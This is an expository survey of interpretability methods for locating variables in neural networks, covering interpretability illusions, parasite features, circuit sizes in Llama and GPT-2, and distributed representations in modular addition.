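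With a rotation, swapping a single direction between one pair of inputs can change n by at most ½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|), where the bars denote length. This limit is 3 in the example, but it would be 1 if g were 1 or −1 instead of 3 or −3. The best rotation would then raise n from −1 to 0, which is not positive, so the verb would stay singular. An invertible linear map can stretch as well as rotate. It can triple g first, which restores the values of 3 and −3, and then rotate by 45 degrees, so the swap again makes n equal to 2.

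### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this kind of result an interpretability illusion. It has two ingredients:

- A disconnected direction varies with the variable, but changing the activations along it never affects the output. In the example, this is g.
- A dormant direction can change the output, but the activations hardly vary along it on the inputs under study. In the example, this is n.

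Neither the disconnected direction nor the dormant direction passes an intervention test alone, but a mixture of the two can. If the mixture makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, swapping the activations' component along the mixture moves them along the dormant direction by an amount proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

They also built a small linear network that copies its input. Its three hidden neurons are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third neuron appears to carry x to the output, since h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is always 0. But with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃.

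They looked for the illusion in a trained model, GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name that has not been repeated. Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that pass on the position of the repeated name, and later heads that use this position to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little. A matrix maps the MLP's 3,072 neurons to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later.

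Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The swaps exchanged the order of the two names. The table gives the average percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured as the difference between their output scores. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

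| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its part that they do not read | 0% | 13.9% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The two parts of the direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the 45-degree argument predicts. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP behaves similarly, with an effect of 62%.

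In the residual stream, removing the unread part makes little difference. Every direction there can affect at least one later component, so the researchers counted a direction as read if it affected the three heads most responsible for copying the name. The DAS direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction those heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The researchers concluded that the DAS direction is largely faithful to the model's computation.

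They recommend searching in the residual stream because it is a bottleneck. Every component that writes to the last token adds its result there, so information from earlier layers cannot bypass the swap at that token. Information can bypass a swap in an MLP, because the residual stream runs past it. They expect misleading directions in any unused MLP between two components that communicate through the stream, because the MLP's activations will usually reflect the information being passed and its output matrix can usually write that information to the stream.

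The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL, where DAS found directions in MLP layers that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part or swapped the whole MLP.

They also studied ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a simple correction to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, a one-dimensional intervention on the activations closely matched the effect of these edits. Without the disconnected part, every intervention scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model becomes certain of the new answer. This may explain an earlier finding that ROME can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it. An edit may legitimately create a new pathway, but then its success is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

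### Must a faithful variable avoid directions that nothing reads?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. An explanation can be faithful even if its variable lies along a direction that later layers read only in part. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

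A simple case supports the first objection. Suppose a layer stores x in two neurons, as (x, x), and later layers read only the second. The variable lies along (1, 1)/√2, and half of that direction's squared length comes from the neuron that later layers don't read. But swapping along this direction changes (x, x) into (x′, x′), which is what the network computes when the input is x′. A match can therefore be true even when later layers don't read part of its direction.

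The three-neuron network also supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues showed that one can rotate its hidden layer so that the supposedly illusory direction carries the signal, while one of the other two axes is disconnected and the other dormant. This direction passes the test they applied to GPT-2. If we remove the part of it that doesn't affect the output, it points along (0, 2, 1), and a swap along that direction still changes the output from x to x′. Nothing in this linear network makes h₃ a better location for the variable than the supposedly illusory direction, unless we have an independent reason to prefer the original neurons.

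The MLP results are harder to dismiss. Swapping either the whole layer or only the part that later layers read works in the (x, x) example but does not work well in the MLP.

Makelov and colleagues thought it unlikely that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the position and normally cancel each other. When they replaced the MLP with one that had random weights and added the change in its output to the real MLP's output, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction therefore seems to depend more on where the MLP is in the network than on what the MLP has learned.

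The objection about training has some merit, but it does not justify the standard use of DAS. Simple memorisation is an unlikely cause, because Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The training objective is a more likely cause. DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect until the model assigns the target a probability close to 1.

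Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional supports in this way in the residual streams of six models with 124 million to one billion parameters. At each site, meaning one layer and one region of the sentence, they compared DAS with swapping the complete state. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though swapping the complete state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of swapping the complete state, most of the excess disappeared.

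However, having a larger effect than the complete state does not prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted also had a larger effect, 140.7% against 123.6%.

### Parasite features

A connected direction can also produce a false match. For example, a language model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", so later layers may read a gender direction even though it plays no part in choosing the verb. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues extended the analysis to such cases with three definitions.

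- A discriminative direction separates two classes of input. Activations from one class all lie above some positive threshold along it, and those from the other class all lie below the corresponding negative one.
- A steering direction controls an output. Moving the activations far enough along it in one direction produces one kind of answer, and moving them far enough the other way produces the other.
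- A parasite feature is a combination of the two that passes as a variable of the algorithm, although the directions operate independently in the network.

They don't formally define "independently", but they give two conditions, either of which should generally be sufficient. One is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the steering direction's boundary. Illusions made of disconnected and dormant directions are then a special case. In general, a steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, and the two directions need not be perpendicular.

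To join the directions, a linear map converts each unit of difference along the discriminative direction into k units of movement along the steering direction. Whether a suitable k exists depends on five quantities:

- D, the discriminative threshold, so that activations from different classes differ by more than 2D;
- s, the largest difference between two activations of the same class along the discriminative direction;
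- t, the steering threshold;
- m, the largest distance of any activation from zero along the steering direction;
- c, the smallest distance of any activation from a steering threshold.

A swap between classes must move the activations by more than m + t to be sure of producing the new answer, so k must be greater than (m + t)/2D. A swap within a class must move them by less than c to be sure of preserving the answer, so k must be less than c/s. Both are possible if

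c/s > (m + t)/2D.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if this separation condition holds and the two directions are not parallel, some invertible linear map, using only one coordinate for the class variable, matches the network to an algorithm that computes the class and uses it to choose the answer.

The theorem also needs the assumption that the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's before any swap. Its proof shows that swaps within a class leave the network's answer unchanged, so the answer after a swap is correct only if it was correct before. Algorithm 1 in the two-neuron example violates this assumption, because a swap between two feminine subjects leaves the verb singular. The addition task below does not have this problem, since the model almost always gives the right sum.

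Rotations need stricter conditions because we cannot choose k freely for them. A general linear map can measure a difference along one direction and add a multiple of it along another, but a rotation must use the same direction for both. The theorem for rotations requires that D > m + t and that s plus the largest within-class difference along the steering direction be less than 2c. In the two-neuron example, m is 1 and t can be as small as we like. When g is 3 or −3, D can be almost 3 and both conditions hold. When g is 1 or −1, D stays below 1 and the first condition fails. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a rotation is not guaranteed to be safe when they fail.

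### Gender, verbs and addition

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each rotated the residual stream, applied an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and then swapped the first of the two.

Sutter and colleagues trained a map in Pythia-1b to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. They used 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 new pairs for testing. The training also included pairs with the same gender, for which the verb's odds were supposed to stay the same. A competent English model should contain no variable that sets the verb's number according to the subject's gender, yet the map had strong effects across the layers. Pure rotations had weaker but still noticeable effects.

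Stretching helped more in some models than in others. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 8, while the more flexible map, which allows stretching, multiplied them by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12, so a plain rotation found the false variable equally well.

The addition task is more worrying because researchers had already proposed its variable, the carry, in a benchmark as a plausible part of the algorithm, whereas nobody would propose that gender makes verbs plural. When we add 27 and 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so we carry one to the tens. In 18 + 11, there is no carry. Swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such sums, but earlier attempts with rotations had not found a carry variable. The more flexible map found one, with its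 best result in layer 20.

Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the same carry information change the answer by other amounts. For every amount from 1 to 9, the map succeeded in at least 96.6% of tests. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry, so a high score for a change of 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the variable. These results don't prove that the model doesn't use it, because a map could also produce the wrong change from information that the model does use for carrying.

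### Looking at the landscape and removing the plane

We can't tell from a high score whether the model or the linear map joined the two directions. To find out, the researchers drew a landscape of the two coordinates that the map had processed. They moved the activations of randomly chosen prompts to points across this plane, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how its output changed.

If the variable is genuine, each class of input should already lie in the region that produces its answer. This was true for ordinary agreement, where singular and plural subjects lay in the regions for singular and plural verbs. But for gender and verb number, the inputs separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. The carry landscape looked similar to this second case. Inputs with and without a carry lay side by side in a region where the answer did not change, and the regions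 where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay in a perpendicular direction.

The two-neuron example has the same geometry. The inputs lie at (−3, −1) and (3, −1), so they differ only horizontally, but the verb changes only when the vertical coordinate n crosses 0. A genuine gender-to-number variable would put the feminine subjects above the line n = 0.

The researchers also removed the two-dimensional plane from Llama's residual stream. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The plane is therefore hardly necessary for addition, even though swaps within it can control the answer.

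This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the proposed carry variable. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for a missing component, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the model wasn't using it. A second copy of the variable would also keep the loss small. The model might also represent the carry non-linearly somewhere else. They could not run the removal test for gender and verb number, because the model does not do that task.

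### Activations that no input produces

Another warning sign is that a swap may create activations unlike any the network normally has. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports such divergence with DAS, with sparse autoencoders, and with a simpler method that moves activations along the average difference between two classes. The Earth Mover's Distance, the least movement needed to turn one collection of points into another, was larger between altered and natural activations than between two natural samples.

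They distinguish harmless divergence, which does not affect behaviour, from pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways. In the two-neuron example, no input makes g equal to 0, but setting it to 0 is harmless because nothing in the network uses g. Setting n to 2 is pernicious in this test because it changes the verb through a neuron that gender does not normally affect.

A check for unusual activations can miss parasite features. If a model also processes plural subjects, n is sometimes positive in ordinary use, so a swap that makes n positive may produce activations close to natural ones, though not close to those this subject would produce.

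### Which kind of locality blocks these matches?

Limiting the number of dimensions does not rule out false matches, since every support could be a single direction. Requiring the support to lie inside one component does not rule them out either. The misleading direction in GPT-2 Small lies inside one MLP at one token, and the parasite features lie in the residual stream at one layer and one token.

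Limiting the number of neurons does not rule out false matches either if a swap may change neurons partially, since the 45-degree direction involves only two neurons. Requiring swaps to replace whole neurons blocks that direction. Such swaps include only the terms wᵢΔᵢ, so they cannot combine one neuron's variation with another neuron's influence.

Even a match confined to one whole neuron can be misleading when neurons' effects cancel. Suppose the model stored the same information in two other neurons, a = (g + n)/√2 and b = (n − g)/√2, and chose the verb by the sign of a + b, so that its outputs stayed the same. For "The man", a and b are −2.83 and 1.41, and for "The woman", they are 1.41 and −2.83. Replacing only the value of a for "The man" with its value for "The woman" now makes both neurons 1.41 and the verb plural.

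This match is less clearly false, because a varies with gender and does influence the verb. The model's behaviour is independent of gender only because b cancels that influence. A few neurons can have a large effect of this kind only if each is strong and others oppose them. Makelov and colleagues think such near-perfect cancellation is unlikely to be common, although researchers have found attention heads that counteract one another. If such cancellation is uncommon, requiring a match to occupy a few whole neurons should exclude most of these false matches in an MLP, where the neurons form a privileged basis.

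The argument fails in the residual stream. The stream can be rotated without changing the model's outputs, so (g, n) and (a, b) are equally good descriptions of the same activations. Requiring a match to use whole coordinates would reject the false match in one description and accept it in the other.

Swapping the complete state at a site avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on the coordinates. This swap should expose the false gender variable, since a model that gives both "The man" and "The woman" singular verbs has no plural verb to transfer. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest that causal abstraction also require the effect to be one the network itself produces at the site. But a complete swap between two addition problems transfers much more than whether there was a carry, so it cannot test the carry separately. For a variable like that, researchers need evidence such as the landscape,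 the removal test, and a trace of which components write to the direction and which read it. Makelov and colleagues traced their residual-stream direction this way and found that the heads already known to pass on the name's position write to it.

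## How few components carry a variable in trained language models?

Requiring a match to use whole MLP neurons excludes many false matches, but this is reasonable only if trained models keep their variables in few neurons. An early way to test this was sparse probing, in which researchers let a probe read only a few neurons and check how well it predicts some property of the text. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes in 2023 to find features that small groups of neurons represent, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). Probing doesn't show whether the model uses those neurons, so later studies change or remove them and measure the effect on the output.

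### The subject-verb benchmark

Arora and colleagues looked for small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They used a standard subject-verb agreement benchmark with four sentence templates. Each sentence has a counterfactual version in which one noun changes between singular and plural, and the verb changes with it.

| Position of the verb | Original | Counterfactual |
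|---|---|---|
| Right after the subject | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

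For each template, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it. They measured the model's preference, m, as the output score of the right verb form minus that of the other form. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they replaced the activations of all neurons outside it with their averages over the data. To measure its completeness, they averaged the circuit's own neurons instead. The ideal scores are again 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Only MLP neurons count as parts of the circuit in this comparison, and the attention heads keep running.

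### Scoring half a million neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Swapping them one by one would take far too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect from gradients and put the neurons with the highest scores into the circuit. They compared two ways of estimating the effect.

The first, integrated gradients, moves a neuron in small steps from its activation on the counterfactual sentence, v′, to its activation on the original, v. At each step, it records the slope of m, or how fast m changes as the activation rises. The neuron's score is

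(v − v′) × (average slope).

Averaging matters because the slope can change between v′ and v. Suppose v′ is 0 and v is 2, and m rises at a slope of 1 until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The slope at v is zero, so a score based on that slope alone would miss the neuron's effect. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 1, the true change in m. With enough steps, the score equals the effect of swapping that neuron alone, and Arora and colleagues used ten steps.

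The second method, RelP (relevance patching), needs only one gradient calculation. For each input, it treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers. For example, Llama's neurons use a function called SiLU, which multiplies a number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. RelP holds that factor, the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values for the current input.

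Each neuron also multiplies two quantities, so the usual calculation would count its activation twice. If the quantities are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, and the calculation credits each quantity with all 6. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6. These approximations affect only the choice of neurons, because the final tests use the original model.

Both methods score neurons individually, so they can miss a pair of neurons that matter only together, like the ⊕ pair that a greedy search fails to find.

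### About 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is about one in 2,300 of the model's neurons. But each neuron counts once per token position, and "The secretaries near the cars" has six positions, including a marker at the start. This gives about 2.75 million candidates, of which the circuit includes about one in 14,000. The circuit may also contain fewer than 200 different neurons. In the template with a prepositional phrase, one neuron in layer 19 appears in the circuit at the subject, the preposition and the last noun.

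The result depends on using MLP activations, which have a privileged basis. Using MLP outputs instead gave circuits about 100 times larger. The activations' scores vary more widely and include more extreme values, so fewer neurons account for the same total effect.

Arora and colleagues also built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These were somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits when the researchers chose the members with integrated gradients, but about the same size when they used RelP. In two other models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, circuits of MLP activations were again much smaller than circuits of MLP outputs (about 100 times smaller in the 2B model) and were close in size to the SAE circuits.

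The neurons in a 200-neuron circuit for agreement need not all carry the variable "the subject is plural". Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for the template with a prepositional phrase. At the subject and the preposition, it contains middle-layer neurons that respond to the number of a noun, including one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last noun, just before the verb, it contains late-layer neurons that respond to verb forms. The circuit therefore seems to hold at least two quantities, the number of the subject and the form of the next verb, and the support of either one could be much smaller than the circuit.

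The subject's grammatical number could also occupy a larger part of the model than the circuit, because the attention heads kept running in these tests and can carry the number to the verb along directions in the residual stream that involve many coordinates. An interchange intervention on the plural neurons at the subject would test more directly where the model holds the number, since faithfulness and completeness only measure how the whole circuit affects the verb.

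The templates may also make the circuit look smaller than it would be in ordinary text. Averaging a neuron's activation over sentences with the same structure preserves whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit then has to supply only what varies, mainly whether the verb is singular or plural. Arora and colleagues repeated the search without counterfactual sentences, and MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than the other parts of the model, but the sentences came from the same four templates.

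### From Dallas to Austin

A question with an intermediate step comes closer to having a named variable. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can first work out the state, Texas, and then its capital. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 50 such questions in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit.

The circuit for Dallas had 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers selected 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups. Two neurons respond to Texas, one in layer 6 and the other in layer 21. Two more respond to Dallas and similar places. The other four groups have six neurons for "capital", six for "state", four that promote capital cities in general, and three that promote "Austin".

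They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states, as we would expect if the neurons carried the intermediate step.

One neuron in layer 23 promotes capitals. Changing its activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions. The model must have computed the state, because the question doesn't name it.

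*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced hand selection with an automatic method that sorts the neurons into 64 groups according to what influences them and what they influence. The intact model gave the correct answer, "Austin", a probability of 96.5%. When one group that promotes capitals was set to zero, "Texas" became the top answer, with 93.4%. Removing the group for Dallas and Texas had a weaker effect, lowering "Austin" to 52.7% and raising "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing most other groups had little effect.

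The two Texas neurons are also only part of what carries the variable "which state", which has 50 possible values. If each state had two neurons of its own, the variable would occupy 100. The model seems to use separate neurons for each value of a sum's last digit. For each of the ten digits, Arora and colleagues found neurons whose scores distinguish sums ending in that digit from all others. The best neuron for the digit 1 ranks a random sum ending in 1 above a random sum with a different last digit 99.9% of the time. Under a limit of five neurons, each value of a variable could therefore qualify separately while the whole variable did not.

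Steering is also a weaker test than an interchange intervention, because multiplying an activation by −4 may give it a value that no input produces.

### Attention heads

Wang and colleagues traced the best-known circuit of attention heads in 2022, for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains that they found name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated one. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) also lists backup name-mover heads. All these heads contribute to the behaviour, but they do different jobs, so counting them doesn't show how many heads carry one variable.

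He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used interchange interventions to measure how few attention heads carry a variable. They swapped the heads' activations between 2,048 pairs of prompts and recorded how often the swap transferred the answer. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 Small and found that three heads were enough to meet their threshold. No single head or pair among the model's 144 heads met it, so three is the exact minimum at that threshold.

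They repeated the test on five models with the same architecture and training recipe but different random seeds. Each needed only two heads, and in each model exactly one pair worked. Under a limit of two heads, the match would therefore fail in GPT-2 Small but hold in the other five models, even though all six solve at least 98.9% of the prompts. The number of heads also depends on the threshold. When the swap had to succeed in 95% of cases, some of the five models needed two heads and others three. In one model, the minimum went from two to three and back during the second half of training.

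The variable in this test is the answer itself, which may be easier to find in a few heads than an intermediate quantity. For fact recall, an instruction-following model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, and one with 3 billion needed exactly three. He and colleagues also studied an intermediate variable, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, in 30 small recurrent networks that were all perfectly accurate. Ten of the networks carried this variable in two hidden units, nineteen in three and one in four.

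In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a small set of attention heads that carry an intermediate variable in a much larger model, Llama-70B. The model had to pick an item of a given type, such as a fruit, from a list. The variable is the criterion ("is this a fruit?"), which the model has to apply to the list. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens. The researchers replaced only the queries at the end of one prompt with those from another. If the first prompt asked for a vehicle and the second for a fruit, the model should now pick the fruit from the first list.

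Swapping one head was often not enough, because other heads could counteract the change. Swapping a small set of heads, chosen by a trained mask, gave the predicted item in 86% of tests. This is good evidence that the heads carry the criterion, because the two prompts' lists shared no items, so the swap could not simply have copied the source's answer.

### Do the same components serve other inputs?

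If a few components hold a variable, they should hold it on new inputs too. Sharma and colleagues chose attention heads using types of object as the criterion, then tested the same heads on other criteria. The swap succeeded in 84% of tests for a person's profession, 58% for the country of a landmark, 50% for a person's nationality and only 4% for words that rhyme.

The heads also worked with lists in other formats and languages, but they worked poorly when the question came before the list. In that case, the model seems to check each item as it reads the list and store the result with that item. Changing only the order of the prompt can therefore change which components carry out the same abstract step.

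Smaller tasks also give mixed results. *Failure by Interference* (2025) lists twelve heads in GPT-2 Small that help balance parentheses, a task with four sub-tasks. It finds that eleven of these heads serve only one sub-task, whereas a single head in CodeLlama, a larger model, serves all four.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits across six tasks and five models. For each input, they scored components with either RelP or EAP-IG, a method based on integrated gradients, and selected the top 10%. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components and once with neurons. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its inputs. The table gives the results for both methods, with EAP-IG first.

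| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an input's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

The same heads and MLP layers recur across inputs, but they mostly serve all the tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were whole MLP layers. Earlier research found that the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani point out that tasks with overlapping circuits need not use the same algorithm, since some components may be necessary for almost anything the model does.

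The neurons are specific to their task, but few of them recur. This is only weak evidence against small supports. A tenth of the neurons in these models is at least 22,900, and 4% of that is about 900, which could include a shared group of 200. The choice of method is a bigger problem, because only 16% of the neurons that either method put into a task's circuit were in both circuits.

Some groups of neurons serve several tasks. Feucht and colleagues, cited by Shilov and colleagues, found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers both in ordinary sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

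### Ordinary text

In most of these studies, the researchers first chose a task. Shilov and colleagues instead searched for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they picked the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then looked for neurons that appeared together in these selections more often than chance would predict, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

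On another ten million prompts, they tested each group in some or all of its layers. Zeroing the group had to change the model's prediction substantially. Zeroing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except a few that ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, had to leave it nearly unchanged. Zeroing the group together with those other neurons also had to change the prediction, so that a group couldn't pass just because its layers didn't matter.

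One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured how much the prediction changed using KL divergence, which is zero if the prediction stays the same. Removing all six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping them and four of the frequently influential neurons, but removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave only 0.053. Removing any one of the six alone did almost no damage. Because the neurons act redundantly, a test that removes one at a time would miss the whole group.

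Another group, made up of nine neurons in the first seven layers, detects the plural ending "-s". When these neurons are set to zero, the model continues as if the preceding word were singular. They come close to being a small set that carries the variable "the word is plural" in ordinary text, but this test does not show that they can also carry the value "singular" into another sentence.

Such groups are common, but they cover only a minority of the text. On 10.3% of the test prompts, at least one group passed all the tests for one or more layers. The share was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. Even on these prompts, a group explains only what its layers contribute to the prediction. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the other prompts remain unexplained because their search may have missed some groups, and because some of the model's computations may not be confined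 to a few neurons.

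## What does the requirement miss when variables are spread out or share neurons?

A network can use a variable that is spread across many neurons, or store more variables than it has neurons. Requiring each variable to have its own small support then rejects a correct assignment. The cause may be the limit on size, the rule that supports must not overlap, or the choice of coordinates. A rotation can correct a poor choice of coordinates, but it cannot give each variable its own dimension when a layer has more variables than dimensions.

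### One variable across 100 neurons

Suppose each of 100 neurons has an activation of 1 when a variable V is true and −1 when it is false. Later layers average the 100 activations and answer "yes" if the result is positive. We take a base where V is false and a source where it is true, and swap k of the neurons. Now k neurons are at 1 and 100 − k are at −1, so the average is

(2k − 100)/100.

| Neurons swapped | Average | Answer |
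|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | no |
| 5 | −0.9 | no |
| 50 | 0 | no |
| 51 | 0.02 | yes |
| 100 | 1 | yes |

Swapping fewer than 50 neurons never changes the answer. If V is true half the time, every such set has an IIA of 50%, the same as when no neurons are swapped. The smallest sufficient support has 51 neurons, and any 51 are sufficient, so there are about 10²⁹ smallest supports. If later layers answered "yes" only when the average was above 0.5, the swap would have to include at least 76 neurons.

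A removal test gives a very different number. If we set 99 of the neurons to zero, the remaining one still gives the average the right sign, so a circuit of one neuron seems to be enough.

Spreading a variable this way can make it less sensitive to noise. Suppose each activation also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single activation then has the wrong sign about 16% of the time, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is almost never wrong.

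The problem here is the choice of coordinates. The single direction (1, …, 1)/10 carries V, and swapping the coordinate along it always has the predicted effect.

Swapping only whole neurons can also make two variables look inseparable. Let A and B each be 1 or −1, and suppose the first 50 neurons each have activation A + B and the other 50 each have A − B. The sum of all the neurons is 100A, and the first half minus the second half is 100B. If A and B are both −1 in the base run and both 1 in the source run, the second half is 0 in both runs. It stays at 0 whichever neurons we swap, so the sum and the difference remain equal. Swapping whole neurons therefore can't change A without changing B, although a rotation gives each variable its own dimension.

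A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that rotating perpendicular feature directions can make neurons polysemantic while keeping the directions perpendicular. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore don't show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

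### Neurons and rotations in a trained network

Variables also seem to be spread out in the network that Geiger and colleagues trained on hierarchical equality. A rotation matched both equalities with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, but neighbouring neurons reached only 60%.

They also converted the rotation into an assignment of whole neurons. They found the largest entry in the rotation matrix, paired its coordinate with its neuron, set both aside, and repeated this until every coordinate had a neuron. This assignment had an IIA of 73%. For the left equality alone, the best rotation reached 99% and the converted assignment reached 60%. In the BERT experiment, the conversion lowered the IIA from 100% to 51%.

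The 73% is a safer comparison than the 60%. The paper lists the same nine scores for the search among neighbouring neurons in both the equality and BERT experiments, so one set is probably a copying error.

Neither number rules out a small set of scattered neurons, because the search tried only neighbouring neurons and the conversion produced only one candidate. PLOT found sets of five and six neurons in a network of the same shape. A successful rotation therefore shows that a variable can be matched without finding a small set of neurons, but doesn't prove that the variable is spread out.

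### Adding numbers with waves

In the 100-neuron example, each neuron has a copy of the variable. In networks that learn modular addition, a single active neuron may favour a wrong answer. The task is to add a and b and keep the remainder after dividing by p. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in 2023, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) recount in *Modular addition without black-boxes*:

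1. For a handful of frequencies k, each a multiple of 2π/p, the network represents a by cos(ka) and sin(ka), and does the same for b.
2. The MLP layer combines these into cos(k(a + b)) and sin(k(a + b)).
3. The score of each candidate answer c is the sum of cos(k(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1, so that answer gets the highest score.

The algorithm's intermediate variable is the angle k(a + b). Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the MLP computes it. Yip and colleagues did so for a transformer with 512 MLP neurons and p = 59, whose attention heads always give the two numbers equal weight. Averaging the representations of a and b produces a wave at half the required angle, s = k(a + b)/2. Each neuron has a phase φ and computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. Its weight on the score of c is proportional to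 cos(kc + 2φ). Adding up neurons with many different phases approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, so the layer performs numerical integration.

For example, take eight neurons with phases 45 degrees apart, and numbers for which s is 0. The right answer then has an angle kc of 0. Only three neurons are active:

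| Phase φ | Activation | Contribution to the score of c | Angle kc it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | cos(kc) | 0° |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 cos(kc + 90°) | −90° |
| 315° | 0.71 | 0.71 cos(kc − 90°) | 90° |

Two of the three favour wrong answers, but their contributions cancel exactly and leave cos(kc), which is highest at the right answer.

A partial swap can produce an answer that neither input would give. Suppose a large group of neurons with evenly spread phases encodes an angle, which is 0 degrees in the base input and 90 in the source. Swapping a random half of the neurons adds two waves of equal size, and their sum peaks at 45 degrees. In the 100-neuron example, by contrast, the answer either flips or stays the same.

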